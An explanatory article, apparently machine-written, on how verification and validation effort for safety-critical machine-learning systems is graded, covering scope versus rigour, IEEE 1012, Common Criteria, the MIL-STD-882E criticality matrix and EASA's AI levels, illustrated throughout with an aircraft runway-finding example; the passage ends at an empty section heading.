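# How verification and validation effort for safety-critical AI systems is scaled and measured

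## Verification, validation and the parts of an AI system they examine

Verification and validation (V&V) are the checks engineers make before anyone relies on a system. Verification checks whether a product meets its requirements. Validation checks whether the product, and the requirements themselves, suit the intended use. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) summarizes the two as checking whether the developers built the system correctly and whether they built the right system.

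Official definitions are messier than this. NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the procedure that the agency's independent V&V programme follows, reproduces two definitions of validation from the engineering standard IEEE 1012. One is only a check against specified requirements, which most engineers would call verification. The other adds that the product should solve the right problem and satisfy its users. The US Department of Energy's *Verification and Validation* entry defines the two terms together, starting with whether the requirements are complete and correct. The wider sense of validation is the useful one, because written requirements never capture everything people intend software to do. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* points out that this intent is partly informal and has to stay that way. A product can therefore meet every written requirement and still disappoint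 its users.

Michael Herrmann, in a University of Edinburgh lecture, illustrates the gap between verification and validation with Volkswagen's diesel engines. Volkswagen programmed the engine software in about 11 million cars to activate the emissions controls only when it recognised a laboratory emissions test. The cars passed in the laboratory (verification) but emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides on the road (validation). Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but a similar gap can arise by accident. A medical-imaging system trained on one university hospital's scans may reach its required accuracy on further scans from that hospital, then make more errors at a hospital that treats mainly veterans or rural patients. The National Academies describe this as a frequent problem.

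### Why checking is graded

A system is safety-critical when its failure can have severe consequences for people or property. This depends more on how the system is used than on its technology. An image classifier that sorts holiday photographs is harmless, but a similar one that detects pedestrians ahead of a car is safety-critical. In a safety assessment, developers list the hazards, estimate how likely and serious each one is, choose safeguards, and write safety requirements for the V&V team to check.

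NASA tells its analysts to ask throughout their work whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it should not, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. IEEE 1012 calls for answers to these questions under every possible variation in operating conditions. A complex system has far more variations than anyone can test, so analysts have to ration their effort. Spreading it evenly would waste money on trivial functions and leave dangerous ones thinly checked.

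NASA therefore lets the intensity and rigour of the work vary with how critical the software is. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, takes the same approach in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, but also considers how heavily people rely on the AI. An AI tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it does need approval if a safety-related activity depends on that output unchecked. Standards turn such judgements into assurance levels, which are grades set mainly by the consequences of failure. A higher level can mean examining more things and examining each one more thoroughly.

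### The lifecycle of a machine-learning component

Safety engineers traditionally draw development as a V. The left arm goes down from requirements to detailed design, implementation is at the bottom, and the right arm goes back up through verification and validation. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by the regulator EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, describes a W-shaped version for machine learning that puts data management, training and the verification of learning in the middle.

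An EASA concept paper of March 2024 sets out the W stage by stage. The paper mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and it excludes models that keep learning in service. It is non-binding guidance for applicants. In June 2026 EASA (2026) proposed a successor covering reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and advanced automation. No full international standard exists yet. EUROCAE (2026), which develops European aviation standards, still lists ED-324, its process standard for aeronautical products that implement AI, as under development.

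Each stage produces artefacts. An artefact is any product of development that someone can examine, such as a requirement, a data set, a trained model, a code file or a test report.

| Stage | Main artefacts |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Component requirements, preliminary architecture, plan for the learning process |
| Operational design domain | Operating parameters with their ranges, distributions and dependencies |
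| Data collection and labelling | Data quality requirements, records of origin, labelling rules, the labelled data, the training, validation and test sets |
| Training | Model architecture, algorithm and settings, training curves, results on the validation set |
| Trained model | Model description, test-set results, stability and robustness results |
| Conversion | Inference model, record of each transformation, comparison with the trained model |
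| Integration | Component on its target hardware, test cases and results |
| Operation | Recorded operating data, monitoring results, problem reports |

System engineers set the initial requirements for a component that, for example, finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft comes in to land. These requirements cover safety, security, function and interfaces with the rest of the aircraft. Later stages add more. A decision to crop every image, for instance, creates a requirement that doesn't come from any of the higher-level ones. EASA calls these derived requirements and wants developers to send them back to the safety assessment, since a choice a data team makes for convenience can affect the whole aircraft.

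The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which the AI component is meant to work. For the runway finder, it would include the weather, the time of day, and properties of the camera image such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. EASA distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain of the whole system. The component's ranges may be narrower (the aircraft may fly in weather outside the runway finder's ODD), and the permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another.

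A team can design an ODD well or badly. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, derived an ODD for a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks, and it was more detailed than others written for the same use. A less detailed ODD can leave out a parameter that matters. If it omits snow on the ground, for example, an image of a snowy runway will count as inside the ODD even though nobody designed for it. EASA calls such an input a novelty. The omission also affects the data, because the ODD determines what the team collects.

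Data management comes next. The team identifies sources, then collects, cleans and labels the images. Labelling here means marking the region of each image that contains the runway. The team then divides the labelled images into three sets. It uses the training set to fit the model's internal parameters, and the validation set to tune settings such as the number of layers and to choose between candidate models. It holds back the test set until the end. The name "validation set" is unfortunate, since the set has little to do with validation in the sense of fitness for use.

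During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce a measure of error on the training set. The team checks performance on the validation set, changes the settings and tries again, often many times. The team then runs the trained model on the test set and checks its stability (small changes to the input should produce only small changes in the output) and its robustness in adverse conditions such as fog.

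The trained model usually runs on a different computer from the one in the aircraft, so engineers convert it into an inference model, a version adapted to the target hardware. They remove parts needed only for training, and they may change the number format or prune connections to save memory. Any of these steps can change the outputs. EASA wants developers to record each transformation, run the inference model on the test data as well, and explain any differences, including those caused by the mathematical libraries. An optimisation that changes the model's behaviour should be moved back to the training stage, where the team verifies its effect.

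During integration, the developer joins the inference model to the conventional software around it, first on the target hardware and then inside its subsystem with representative sensors. Once the system is in operation, the developer records data and watches for drift, which occurs when the real environment gradually departs from the one the training data represented. These records are the first direct evidence of whether the test results predicted performance in use. To update the model, the developer trains a replacement and repeats much of the lifecycle.

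### What changes from conventional software

Programmers write conventional software to a specification. The National Academies observe that for a learned component, the training examples are the specification, which is incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on the assumption that the model will respond sensibly to inputs between its training examples. Models sometimes learn something other than what was intended. Researchers found, for example, that a system for telling bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

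*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for NASA, argues that if data serve as requirements, engineers have to check the data as they would check requirements. Good requirements are valid, complete and consistent, while good data are, among other things, representative, relevant, complete and accurate. Adapting the checks is awkward in places, because a checker has to know what a data set is for before judging it. For example, a data set with equal numbers of common and rare cases misrepresents how often the rare cases occur, but developers often want that balance in training so that the model does not learn to ignore the rare class.

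Machine learning also weakens traceability. In a conventional aircraft system, engineers can trace each system requirement down to the software and back, which helps to show that the software covers every requirement and contains nothing that threatens the aircraft. For the runway finder, this tracing fails between the requirement "detect the runway" and the thousands of labelled images used to express it, and no line of code or single parameter in the trained network corresponds to the requirement. Agogino and colleagues add that the usual performance figures do not map easily onto safety objectives. Most are averages, and learning algorithms tend to achieve a low average error by doing worse on uncommon cases, which may well be the dangerous ones.

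Mathematical proof can verify narrow properties of small networks. The National Academies judged in 2025 that methods for certifying robustness against deliberately misleading inputs did not scale to large, deep networks. Verification of those networks therefore depends on testing, and its results depend heavily on the test set.

Engineers want to know the generalisation gap, which EASA writes essentially as G = |E_out − E_in|, where E_in is the model's error on its training data and E_out is its expected error in operation. Nobody can measure E_out before the system enters service, so engineers use the error on the test set instead. This works only if the test set is trustworthy, so the test set needs its own verification. Engineers must confirm that the regions labelled as runway do contain a runway, since a wrong label can count a correct answer as an error or hide a real error. They must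 also confirm that the images cover the ODD and that none of them were used in training.

A test set can also become less reliable with reuse. Suppose the runway finder fails on foggy images in the final test, and the team adds fog to the training data, retrains, and tests again on the same images. The new score partly reflects how well the team repaired those particular failures, so it is a weaker measure of performance in fog generally. EASA warns that this kind of iteration may invalidate the test set and force the developer to build a new one. This problem has no close counterpart in conventional software, where rerunning an old test after a repair is good practice.

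Even a fresh, accurate test set cannot fully establish how well a system detects unfamiliar objects. The National Academies point out that estimates of this ability depend on the known examples resembling the unfamiliar ones the system will encounter later, and nobody can test that resemblance before deployment.

### Independence and the assurance case

Independence is the separation between those who build a product and those who check it. With machine learning, this separation extends to the data. The National Academies want a separate V&V team to write its own data requirements and collect its own data, so that the tests might include conditions the developers overlooked. EASA also calls data sets independent when they share no data and have a certain level of statistical independence, though it expects to tolerate some overlap when the stakes are low.

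Checking on this scale produces many artefacts, and someone has to explain what they show. Developers in several industries therefore write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Agogino and colleagues set out the kinds of evidence needed for a neural network in an aircraft, from the ODD to the tests of the converted model. They did not say how much evidence is enough at a given level of criticality, leaving that for a later revision.

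## How scope differs from rigour

A developer can check a system more carefully by checking more of it or by checking the same parts more thoroughly. Scope is the range of artefacts, lifecycle stages and operating conditions examined. Rigour is how thoroughly and formally people examine each one, and how well they document the examination. The two are easy to confuse because a higher assurance level usually requires more of both.

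### Where the distinction comes from

The 2004 edition of the V&V standard IEEE 1012 (IEEE, 2005) required greater "intensity" and "rigor" at higher integrity levels, its term for assurance levels. Intensity includes wider analysis across normal and abnormal operating conditions. Rigour includes more formal techniques and recording procedures.

IEEE's example is a hazard analysis, in which analysts work out how software failures could cause harm. At level 4, the highest, they might consider failures in individual modules and document the analysis formally. At level 3, they may consider only significant software failures and record them informally during a design review. The two levels differ in which failures the analysts consider, how far into the design they look, and how they write up the result. A project could change just one of these, for instance by documenting the level 3 analysis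 formally.

The IEEE standard uses "scope", "intensity" and "rigour" inconsistently. Its introduction treats scope as part of intensity, but a later clause lists all three as things that decrease as the integrity level decreases. NASA lets planners change "the scope or intensity and rigor" of a task when new hazards or risks appear, which groups intensity with rigour instead. Intensity is therefore a poor term for planning, and scope and rigour are sufficient without it.

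IEEE (2025) published the current edition in August 2025. Its abstract still includes the four integrity levels and the minimum tasks for each, but doesn't mention intensity or rigour. Anyone citing the 2004 definitions in a new plan should check them against the new text.

Common Criteria, a standard that several governments maintain for evaluating the security of IT products, defines scope and rigour more clearly. In Common Criteria (1999), evaluation effort grows in scope when evaluators include more of the product, in depth when they examine its design and implementation in finer detail, and in rigour when they work in a more structured, formal manner. Common Criteria (2022) still uses these three terms to explain how one level differs from the next.

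The glossary of Common Criteria (2004), a trial version, shows more clearly what more rigour means in practice by ranking several ways of relating one thing to another. For example, the runway finder's trained model is converted into the inference model that runs on the aircraft. To "trace" the conversion, engineers would note informally which parts of the two models correspond. To "demonstrate" that it preserved the model's behaviour, they would need an analysis that leads to that conclusion, perhaps a comparison of the two models' outputs on the test images. A "justification" would explain every step of the argument carefully. To "prove" it, they would need formal mathematics. The scope stays the same throughout because the engineers examine the same conversion each time.

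### The three parts of scope

The definitions of scope in IEEE 1012 and Common Criteria are both too narrow for an AI system. IEEE 1012 defines scope mainly by operating conditions, and Common Criteria defines it by portions of the product. IEEE 1012 deals with lifecycle stages separately, by letting a project that uses only some lifecycle processes conform to the standard if it states which ones.

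A plan needs all three parts, because a team can cover one fully and neglect another. It might examine every artefact at every stage of the runway finder's development but use only images taken in clear daylight. A team can also use the right artefact but miss a stage, because some artefacts are needed at more than one stage, even though each stage produces its own. For example, the same test images are used to check the trained model and, later, the inference model, but a team might run them only on the trained model.

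IEEE asks analysts to examine how software interacts with its environment, its operators and users, the hardware, and other software. Abnormal operating conditions therefore include operator errors, such as entering the wrong value, and hardware failures. The runway finder's operating conditions, for example, include a cracked camera lens as well as fog.

### Depth and independence

Depth, the level of design detail at which people examine an artefact, has features of both scope and rigour. Suppose evaluators have reviewed the overall architecture of the runway finder's subsystem and decide to review its modules as well. They now have more items to look at, which resembles a wider scope, and they learn more about the same subsystem, which resembles greater rigour. But the boundary of what they examine hasn't moved, and their methods may be no more formal than before, so it makes sense to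 record depth separately.

Common Criteria does this for testing. Its 2022 edition has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) and grades several aspects of testing at each one. A dash means the level has no requirement for that aspect.

| Aspect of testing | EAL1 | EAL2 | EAL3 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Depth | – | – | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
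| Independent testing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Between EAL4 and EAL5, the grade for depth rises from 1 to 3 while the other two stay the same. Between EAL5 and EAL6, only coverage rises. The grades rank requirements within a row, so a 3 for depth is not equivalent to a 3 for coverage.

Depth is harder to apply to a neural network than to conventional software. In conventional software, evaluators can examine a subsystem, then a module, then a line of code, and compare each with a requirement. In a network, they soon reach individual parameters, which they cannot compare with a requirement. It is often more useful to go deeper into the data, from summary statistics to individual images and their labels.

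Independence is separate from scope and rigour because it concerns who does the checking. IEEE defines independent V&V as the work of an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Such an organisation can carry out a quick, narrow review, and developers can write a rigorous proof about their own network. Independence does tend to affect scope and rigour, though. For example, a separate team may widen the scope by using its own test data. A single term can also combine rigour with independence. In the Common Criteria glossary, "verify" means a more rigorous check than "confirm" and also requires independent effort by the evaluator.

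### Three awkward cases

Imagine a reviewer who goes through every artefact in the runway finder's lifecycle with a checklist. Is there a document that defines the ODD? Has someone approved the labelling rules? Did the team archive the test results? This review has a wide scope in artefacts and stages but little rigour. (Common Criteria once defined "check" as a quick determination that might need no analysis at all, though an official interpretation later deleted the definition.)

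The checklist will find a missing document, but it will miss a label drawn around a taxiway instead of the runway, because the reviewer confirms that the labels exist without looking at the images. It can also miss contradictions between individually acceptable artefacts, such as an ODD that includes fog and a training set that contains none. NASA tells its analysts to evaluate requirements as a set, because they cannot otherwise determine whether the system will meet a given goal. It applies the same rule to design elements and code. The review also covers no operating conditions, because nobody runs the system.

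A formal proof about one small network is as rigorous as a check can be, but its scope is narrow. Suppose a network takes the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft and advises the pilot which way to turn. Engineers prove that, within a stated range of inputs, it never advises a turn towards the other aircraft. The scope is wider than it first appears, because the proof covers every combination of inputs in that range, including those no tester would have thought to try.

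But the proof covers one property of one artefact. Common Criteria traces security vulnerabilities to failures in requirements, construction or operation, and notes that a product can have every required feature and still be unsuitable. The same holds for safety, and the proof covers only part of the construction. It would miss a bad requirement, for example if turning away from one aircraft sent the pilot towards a third. It would also miss an error introduced when engineers convert the network for the aircraft's computer, unless they repeat the proof on the converted version. In operation, it would miss a faulty sensor that supplies the wrong distance, or a crew that relies on the advice outside the stated range.

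Suppose the team runs the runway finder through a million simulated approaches, and counts an approach as a pass if the region it marks overlaps the runway at all. The runs may cover a very wide range of operating conditions, but the pass criterion is so weak that a region containing one corner of the runway and a large piece of the adjacent taxiway would pass. Another million runs would give a more precise pass rate, but overlap would still be the wrong thing to measure. A stricter criterion would be far more valuable and would probably take less effort, since the team could apply it to the outputs it has already recorded.

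The million runs may also cover some conditions poorly. If only a few hundred include snow, the team has learned little about snow. If the simulator draws fog unrealistically, every foggy run has the same flaw. IEEE requires analysts to examine whether the limits of their modelling are realistic and reasonable, and adding runs does not help them meet that requirement.

### Why one cannot simply replace the other

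A simple model helps to explain these failures. For a particular fault, let *s* be the chance that the checks reach a place where the fault shows, and let *r* be the chance that a check recognises the fault when it gets there. Then:

P(finding the fault) = *s* × *r*

A wider scope mainly raises *s*, and greater rigour mainly raises *r*. When both are well above zero, a team can trade one for the other. For example, if some runway labels are wrong, careful reviewers who check half the images and spot 80% of the bad labels in them will find, on average, 40% of all the bad labels, the same share as hurried reviewers who check every image but spot only 40% of the bad labels.

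If either number is zero, increasing the other cannot compensate. In the million simulated approaches, *r* is zero for a region that lies mostly on the taxiway, so no increase in *s* will reveal the fault. In the proof about the small network, *s* is zero for a faulty sensor, so a more elegant proof would not help.

Even when neither number is zero, a less obvious problem is that *r* varies with the kind of fault. A hurried reviewer may notice a label on the wrong object about as often as a careful reviewer, but is much less likely to notice a label that is a few pixels too wide. The two groups of reviewers may therefore find the same number of bad labels but different ones. If the slightly wide labels lead the system to misjudge the edge of the runway, the hurried review is worse, even though its total is the same.

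Some trading between scope and rigour is unavoidable, but the standards set minimum requirements. IEEE sets minimum tasks for each integrity level and lists optional tasks that can be added. Common Criteria allows a developer to add requirements to an assurance level, or replace one with a stricter version, if the developer justifies the added value. It does not recognise a claim to have met a level "minus" one of its components. A developer therefore can't use an unusually formal design analysis to excuse missing test coverage.

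Checks can also depend on one another, which further limits trading. Carefully comparing the runway labels with the labelling rules is worth little if nobody has checked the rules. Common Criteria handles this by listing, for each requirement, the others it relies on. A developer who leaves one out must explain why the dependency doesn't apply.

### Where the boundary blurs

Branch coverage seems to measure both scope and rigour. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision point, such as rejecting an image if it is too dark and processing it otherwise. Branch coverage is the share of branches that the tests have run. It looks like scope because it is a share of a defined set, but it also looks like rigour because a team that has run every branch in a file has tested that file more thoroughly than a team that has run only a few.

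Whether branch coverage measures scope or rigour depends on what the plan counts. If the plan counts files, branch coverage belongs under rigour because it describes how thoroughly the team tested each file, but if the plan counts branches, it is a finer-grained measure of scope. Counting branches is usually better, because tests can run every branch without checking whether any output is correct, and a plan that treats full branch coverage as proof of rigour will hide this.

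Full branch coverage of the neural network itself means very little as a measure of either scope or rigour. The code that runs a network mostly repeats the same arithmetic whatever the image shows, so a single picture of a runway on a sunny day may be enough to run nearly every branch.

The standards also contain mixed measures. In the Common Criteria glossary, an "exhaustive" analysis must follow a plan that is unambiguous, which is a matter of rigour, and sufficient to cover all possible avenues, which is a matter of scope. The Common Criteria's six grades for design descriptions, also published as an international standard (ISO/IEC, 2023), mix all three kinds of effort. The first three grades move from a basic design to an architectural one and then a modular one, which adds depth. The fourth requires a semi-formal modular design, which adds rigour, and the fifth requires a complete one,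 which arguably adds scope. Someone who knows only that a product has moved up a grade can't tell which of the three has increased.

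## Setting the required assurance level

To set an assurance level, engineers list the system's functions, work out how each could fail, judge how bad the worst result would be, and then look up the level in a table. All the main standards start from severity, but they combine it with different factors and differ in how much credit they give for human supervision of the software.

### Severity and likelihood

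The example scheme in IEEE 1012 assigns an integrity level based on how severe an error's consequences would be, from negligible to catastrophic, and how likely the system is to be in an operating state that contributes to the error. For the runway finder, that state might be an approach in dawn fog. If the consequences would be catastrophic, the function gets level 4 when the state is common, but it can get level 3 when the state is rare. Some combinations allow either of two levels, so assessors may disagree about which to assign.

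Civil aviation sets the level by severity alone. Level A is for items whose failure could be catastrophic, which usually means losing the aircraft and most of the people in it. Level B is for hazardous failures, which may kill or seriously injure a few people. Level C is for major failures, which significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. Level D covers minor failures, and level E covers failures with no effect on safety.

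Aviation also considers likelihood, but at a different point. EASA expects the probability of a failure to fall as its severity rises. Engineers can estimate that probability for hardware, which fails at random, but they don't assign a failure rate to software. Instead, they assume that following a recognised development process at the right level makes the risk of a serious error low enough. The assurance level is therefore used in place of a probability that nobody can calculate, and the assumption behind it is hard to test.

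EASA treats the statistical nature of machine learning as an additional source of uncertainty and keeps the assurance levels for trained networks, even though engineers can count a network's errors on a test set.

### Severity and control in MIL-STD-882E

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, replaces the likelihood of failure with the software's degree of control when assessing software risk. The reasoning is that most software is written for one application, so there is no failure history to estimate a probability from. Engineers can, however, judge how much control the software has over the hardware and whether anything could stop it in time.

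They first put the worst outcome into one of four severity categories. A catastrophic mishap could cause death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cost someone a day's work or cause a loss of at least $100,000, and anything less is negligible. (Each category also has a threshold for environmental damage.)

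Engineers then choose one of five control categories. The matrix combines this category with the hazard's severity to give a software criticality index from 1 (most demanding) to 5.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way to detect a problem and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
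| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
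| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing that affects safety and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 4, the programme must carry out safety-specific testing. At index 3, the testing must be "in-depth", and the programme must also analyse the requirements and the architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. Index 5 requires no safety work, whatever the severity, so the decision to classify something as "no safety impact" is the most consequential one in the matrix.

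### A worked assignment

Suppose an air force installs the runway finder in a transport aircraft to tell the autopilot where to land. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a companion guide from the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, breaks the assignment of an assurance level into steps.

The analysts first list functions, including undocumented ones, which are a particular risk with off-the-shelf components. The function here is to locate the runway and report its position to the autopilot.

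The assessment covers what would happen if each function were unavailable, malfunctioned, ran out of sequence, or ran at the wrong time. If the runway finder reports no position, the autopilot climbs away and tries again, which wastes fuel. If it reports the position late, the aircraft may land hard and need $2 million of repairs, which is rated critical. If it reports a taxiway as the runway, the aircraft may hit another aircraft and kill people, which is rated catastrophic.

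The function's severity rating is that of its worst case, so the runway finder is rated catastrophic. The guide specifies unmitigated severity, the outcome if nothing intervenes. This prevents double counting, because the control category already accounts for interventions. An aircraft with nobody on board could get the same rating, since losing a $10 million airframe is catastrophic on cost alone.

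In this design, the autopilot follows the runway finder all the way to touchdown and nothing checks the reported position, so the runway finder is in control category 1. This makes the index 1, which means the programme must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code as well as test in depth.

The team might now add a separate device that compares the reported position with satellite navigation and orders a climb if the two disagree. This moves the runway finder to control category 2, but the index stays at 1 because a single backup does not reduce the required work for a catastrophic hazard. (If the worst case were critical, the index would move from 1 to 2.) To reach index 2, the aircraft would need redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition. The index would become 3 only if the runway finder just drew a box on a screen while the pilot landed by eye, and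 nobody had to act on the box to avoid an accident.

The network and the severity are the same in every version of this example, and only the network's place in the aircraft changes. The index therefore applies to a function in a particular system and cannot be carried over when the software is used in a different one. The Department of Defense wants control categories re-evaluated when older software becomes part of a larger combination of systems.

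A low index number means that the design needs more analysis and testing, not that it is unacceptable. The index doesn't measure risk, which the programme assesses afterwards using the results of that work.

### How much of the "rigor" is scope

The Department of Defense calls the work required at each index the "level of rigor", which it defines as the depth and breadth of analysis and verification.

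In the matrix, nearly all of the increase is in scope and depth. Rigour increases only between index 4 and index 3, where testing becomes more thorough. Every other change adds an artefact to analyse, and the added artefacts are progressively more detailed, so both scope and depth increase. The matrix does not require the analysis of requirements to be more formal, more independent or better documented at index 1 than at index 3.

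These tasks are a minimum. An appendix of optional guidance recommends more rigorous design, analysis and testing for index 1, and suggests tasks such as independent code reviews and tests with out-of-bounds inputs. Under the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' guide, each programme has its own detailed table of tasks, which the customer must approve. How thorough the work is therefore depends mostly on that table. Two programmes can meet index 1 with quite different amounts of work, so anyone comparing them would need to see the tables.

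The matrix suits neural networks badly. Index 1 adds code analysis to the tasks required at index 2, but the code reveals little about a network's behaviour, and the matrix doesn't mention the training data. MIL-STD-882E defines software as including computer data, which arguably covers the network's parameters, and a careful team might treat the training images as requirements. But a team could probably still claim to have done every index 1 task without examining any of the training images.

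Defence engineers know about this gap. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a conference talk giving the speaker's own views, described a January 2021 draft of a successor, MIL-STD-882F. The draft's cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking". The draft was to include a separate criticality matrix and index for AI, but both were unfinished. Green also described guidelines by Bruce Nagy, a US Navy engineer, that set out fourteen tasks for AI functions, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. A programme chooses which tasks to carry out based on how much confidence it wants.

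The Department of Defense issued Change 1 to the 2012 standard in September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians, but Green, speaking a few weeks later, still found no guidance on AI in the standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical group had identified 62 gaps of all kinds. The Pentagon had not yet decided whether to revise the standard or adopt one from outside government, and the Air Force would prepare MIL-STD-882F only if the responsible council approved. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the current version.

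### EASA's two axes for AI

EASA's March 2024 concept paper (Issue 02) treats criticality and human control separately. Criticality determines the assurance level, as in the rest of aviation. A second classification, the AI level, describes how the person and the AI divide the work.

| AI level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The AI gathers or analyses information | Organising incoming data for a pilot |
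| 1B | The AI suggests options and the person chooses | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | The AI acts, and the person can check every decision and override every action | Automatic landing that the pilot can abort |
| 2B | The AI makes some decisions itself and can help reassign tasks, and the person can still intervene in every action | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, and the person steps in when alerted | One operator watching over a fleet of drones |
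| 3B | The AI decides and acts with nobody involved | – |

Issue 02 gives guidance only for levels 1 and 2. More recently, EASA has also described a level 0, for AI that automatically gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or being linked to a decision.

A system takes the highest AI level that any of its AI functions reaches, and keeps that level even if it hands control back to the pilot during part of a flight. Applicants who are unsure which level applies should choose the higher one. They should classify the whole task that the person shares with the AI, because splitting it into small functions may isolate one that nobody was ever meant to supervise and make the level too high.

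The AI level and the assurance level together determine which objectives a developer must meet, but neither determines the other. EASA notes that a level 1A application, which only supplies information, can still be safety-critical. Under MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, moving the runway finder from the autopilot to an advisory display changed the index from 1 to 3. Under EASA's scheme, the same change would lower the AI level, but the assurance level would fall only if the safety assessment showed that a failure had become less severe. Keeping the two levels separate makes it harder to justify less checking on the grounds that a human supervises the system.

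### What EASA excludes

EASA also limits how critical an AI component may be. For supervised learning, it will initially accept only applications whose AI components contain no level A or B items, because the industry has little operating experience with the guidance and there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of the objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, the methods are even less mature, and EASA will initially accept only level D.

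The limit is stricter for air traffic management software than for aircraft. EASA's table of objectives puts level 2 of the air traffic management scale in the same column as aircraft level C, but the exclusion covers level 2 and not level C. EASA gives no reason for the difference.

Under a second restriction, EASA doesn't for now let developers lower the assurance level of any item inside the AI component. Elsewhere in aviation, engineers can sometimes assign lower levels to items that independently back each other up. For the runway finder, they might want to run two different networks side by side and argue that each needs less assurance because the system would fail only if both failed together. The restriction also applies to the conventional software that prepares the images and processes the results, because that software is part of the component. Read literally, the restriction even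 stops developers from lowering an item's level because it has a backup elsewhere in the aircraft.

An AI runway finder that steers an airliner to touchdown with nothing else to catch its errors would need level A, so EASA would not accept it under Issue 02. The developer would have to use the AI for a less critical function, perhaps to assist a crew that already has a conventional landing system, and show in the safety assessment that its failure would be no worse than major.

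### Where the aviation documents stand

As of early December 2026, none of the new AI documents has replaced this arrangement with a finished rule or standard. EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA intends it to cover the aviation fields named in the Act first and possibly others later. In September 2026, EASA still called it a proposal.

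Proposed Issue 03, dated 3 June 2026, would replace Issue 02. EASA had promised to revisit the limits on levels A and B as experience grew, so anyone planning a project should check whether the proposal keeps them.

SAE International, the American standards body, and EUROCAE are developing the industry standard through a joint committee that has existed since 2019. SAE calls the standard ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324, according to their presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page gives the draft a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, use cases and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require have a target of June 2027, so if the standard arrives on time, its first users will have to work without them.

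### Too much credit for supervisors and monitors

The easiest way to get a level wrong is to assume that someone or something will catch the AI's mistakes. In MIL-STD-882E, this means choosing too favourable a control category. Suppose a pilot watches the runway finder's output during an automatic landing, and the team claims category 3 because a human is present. That category requires redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition, and the protection must work in the time available. A pilot who has four seconds to notice that the aircraft is heading for a taxiway, and who sees only the runway finder's own display, provides neither independence nor time. (The standard's text for category 2 gets the timing condition backwards, apparently by mistake: it assumes that the time available does not exceed the time required to respond.)

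The Department of Defense treats human safeguards inconsistently. It ranks engineered protections above warnings, puts procedures and training last, and advises against relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. But its optional guidance includes an example table for judging defects in finished software, which counts a human action as equal to an independent interlock (a device that physically or electronically blocks a dangerous action). The table rates the risk as "serious" if only one interlock or human action remains to prevent a catastrophe, and "medium" if two remain. A team that counts two inattentive operators as two interlocks will therefore underestimate the risk.

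EASA warns that operators may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that putting a human in the loop is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. How much the human actually relies on the output, which EASA weighs alongside risk, is a better guide to the required assurance level than the human's assigned role. A pilot who independently finds the runway through the windscreen relies on the AI very little, but a pilot who has watched it succeed on 500 approaches may have stopped looking for the runway.

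Automatic monitors raise a similar problem. Suppose the runway finder reports a dangerously wrong position on one approach in 1,000, and a monitor misses one wrong position in 100 when engineers test it on its own. Multiplying the two gives one undetected error in 100,000 approaches. But this is valid only if the failures are independent. The correct formula is:

P(undetected error) = P(network fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the network has failed)

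If the monitor uses the same camera as the network, fog may cause both to fail. If the monitor misses half of the network's errors, an undetected error will occur once in 2,000 approaches, fifty times the first estimate. The team therefore needs to test the monitor on errors the network actually makes rather than on a general set of wrong positions.

EASA accepts monitors that switch to a conventional backup, but developers must evaluate these monitors in the safety assessment and may have to show that they are independent of the AI. EASA lets developers use a monitor to help compensate when they cannot fully explain the network or fully assure its learning process, but not to fill a gap in the safety assessment itself.

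### Levels chosen to fit the budget

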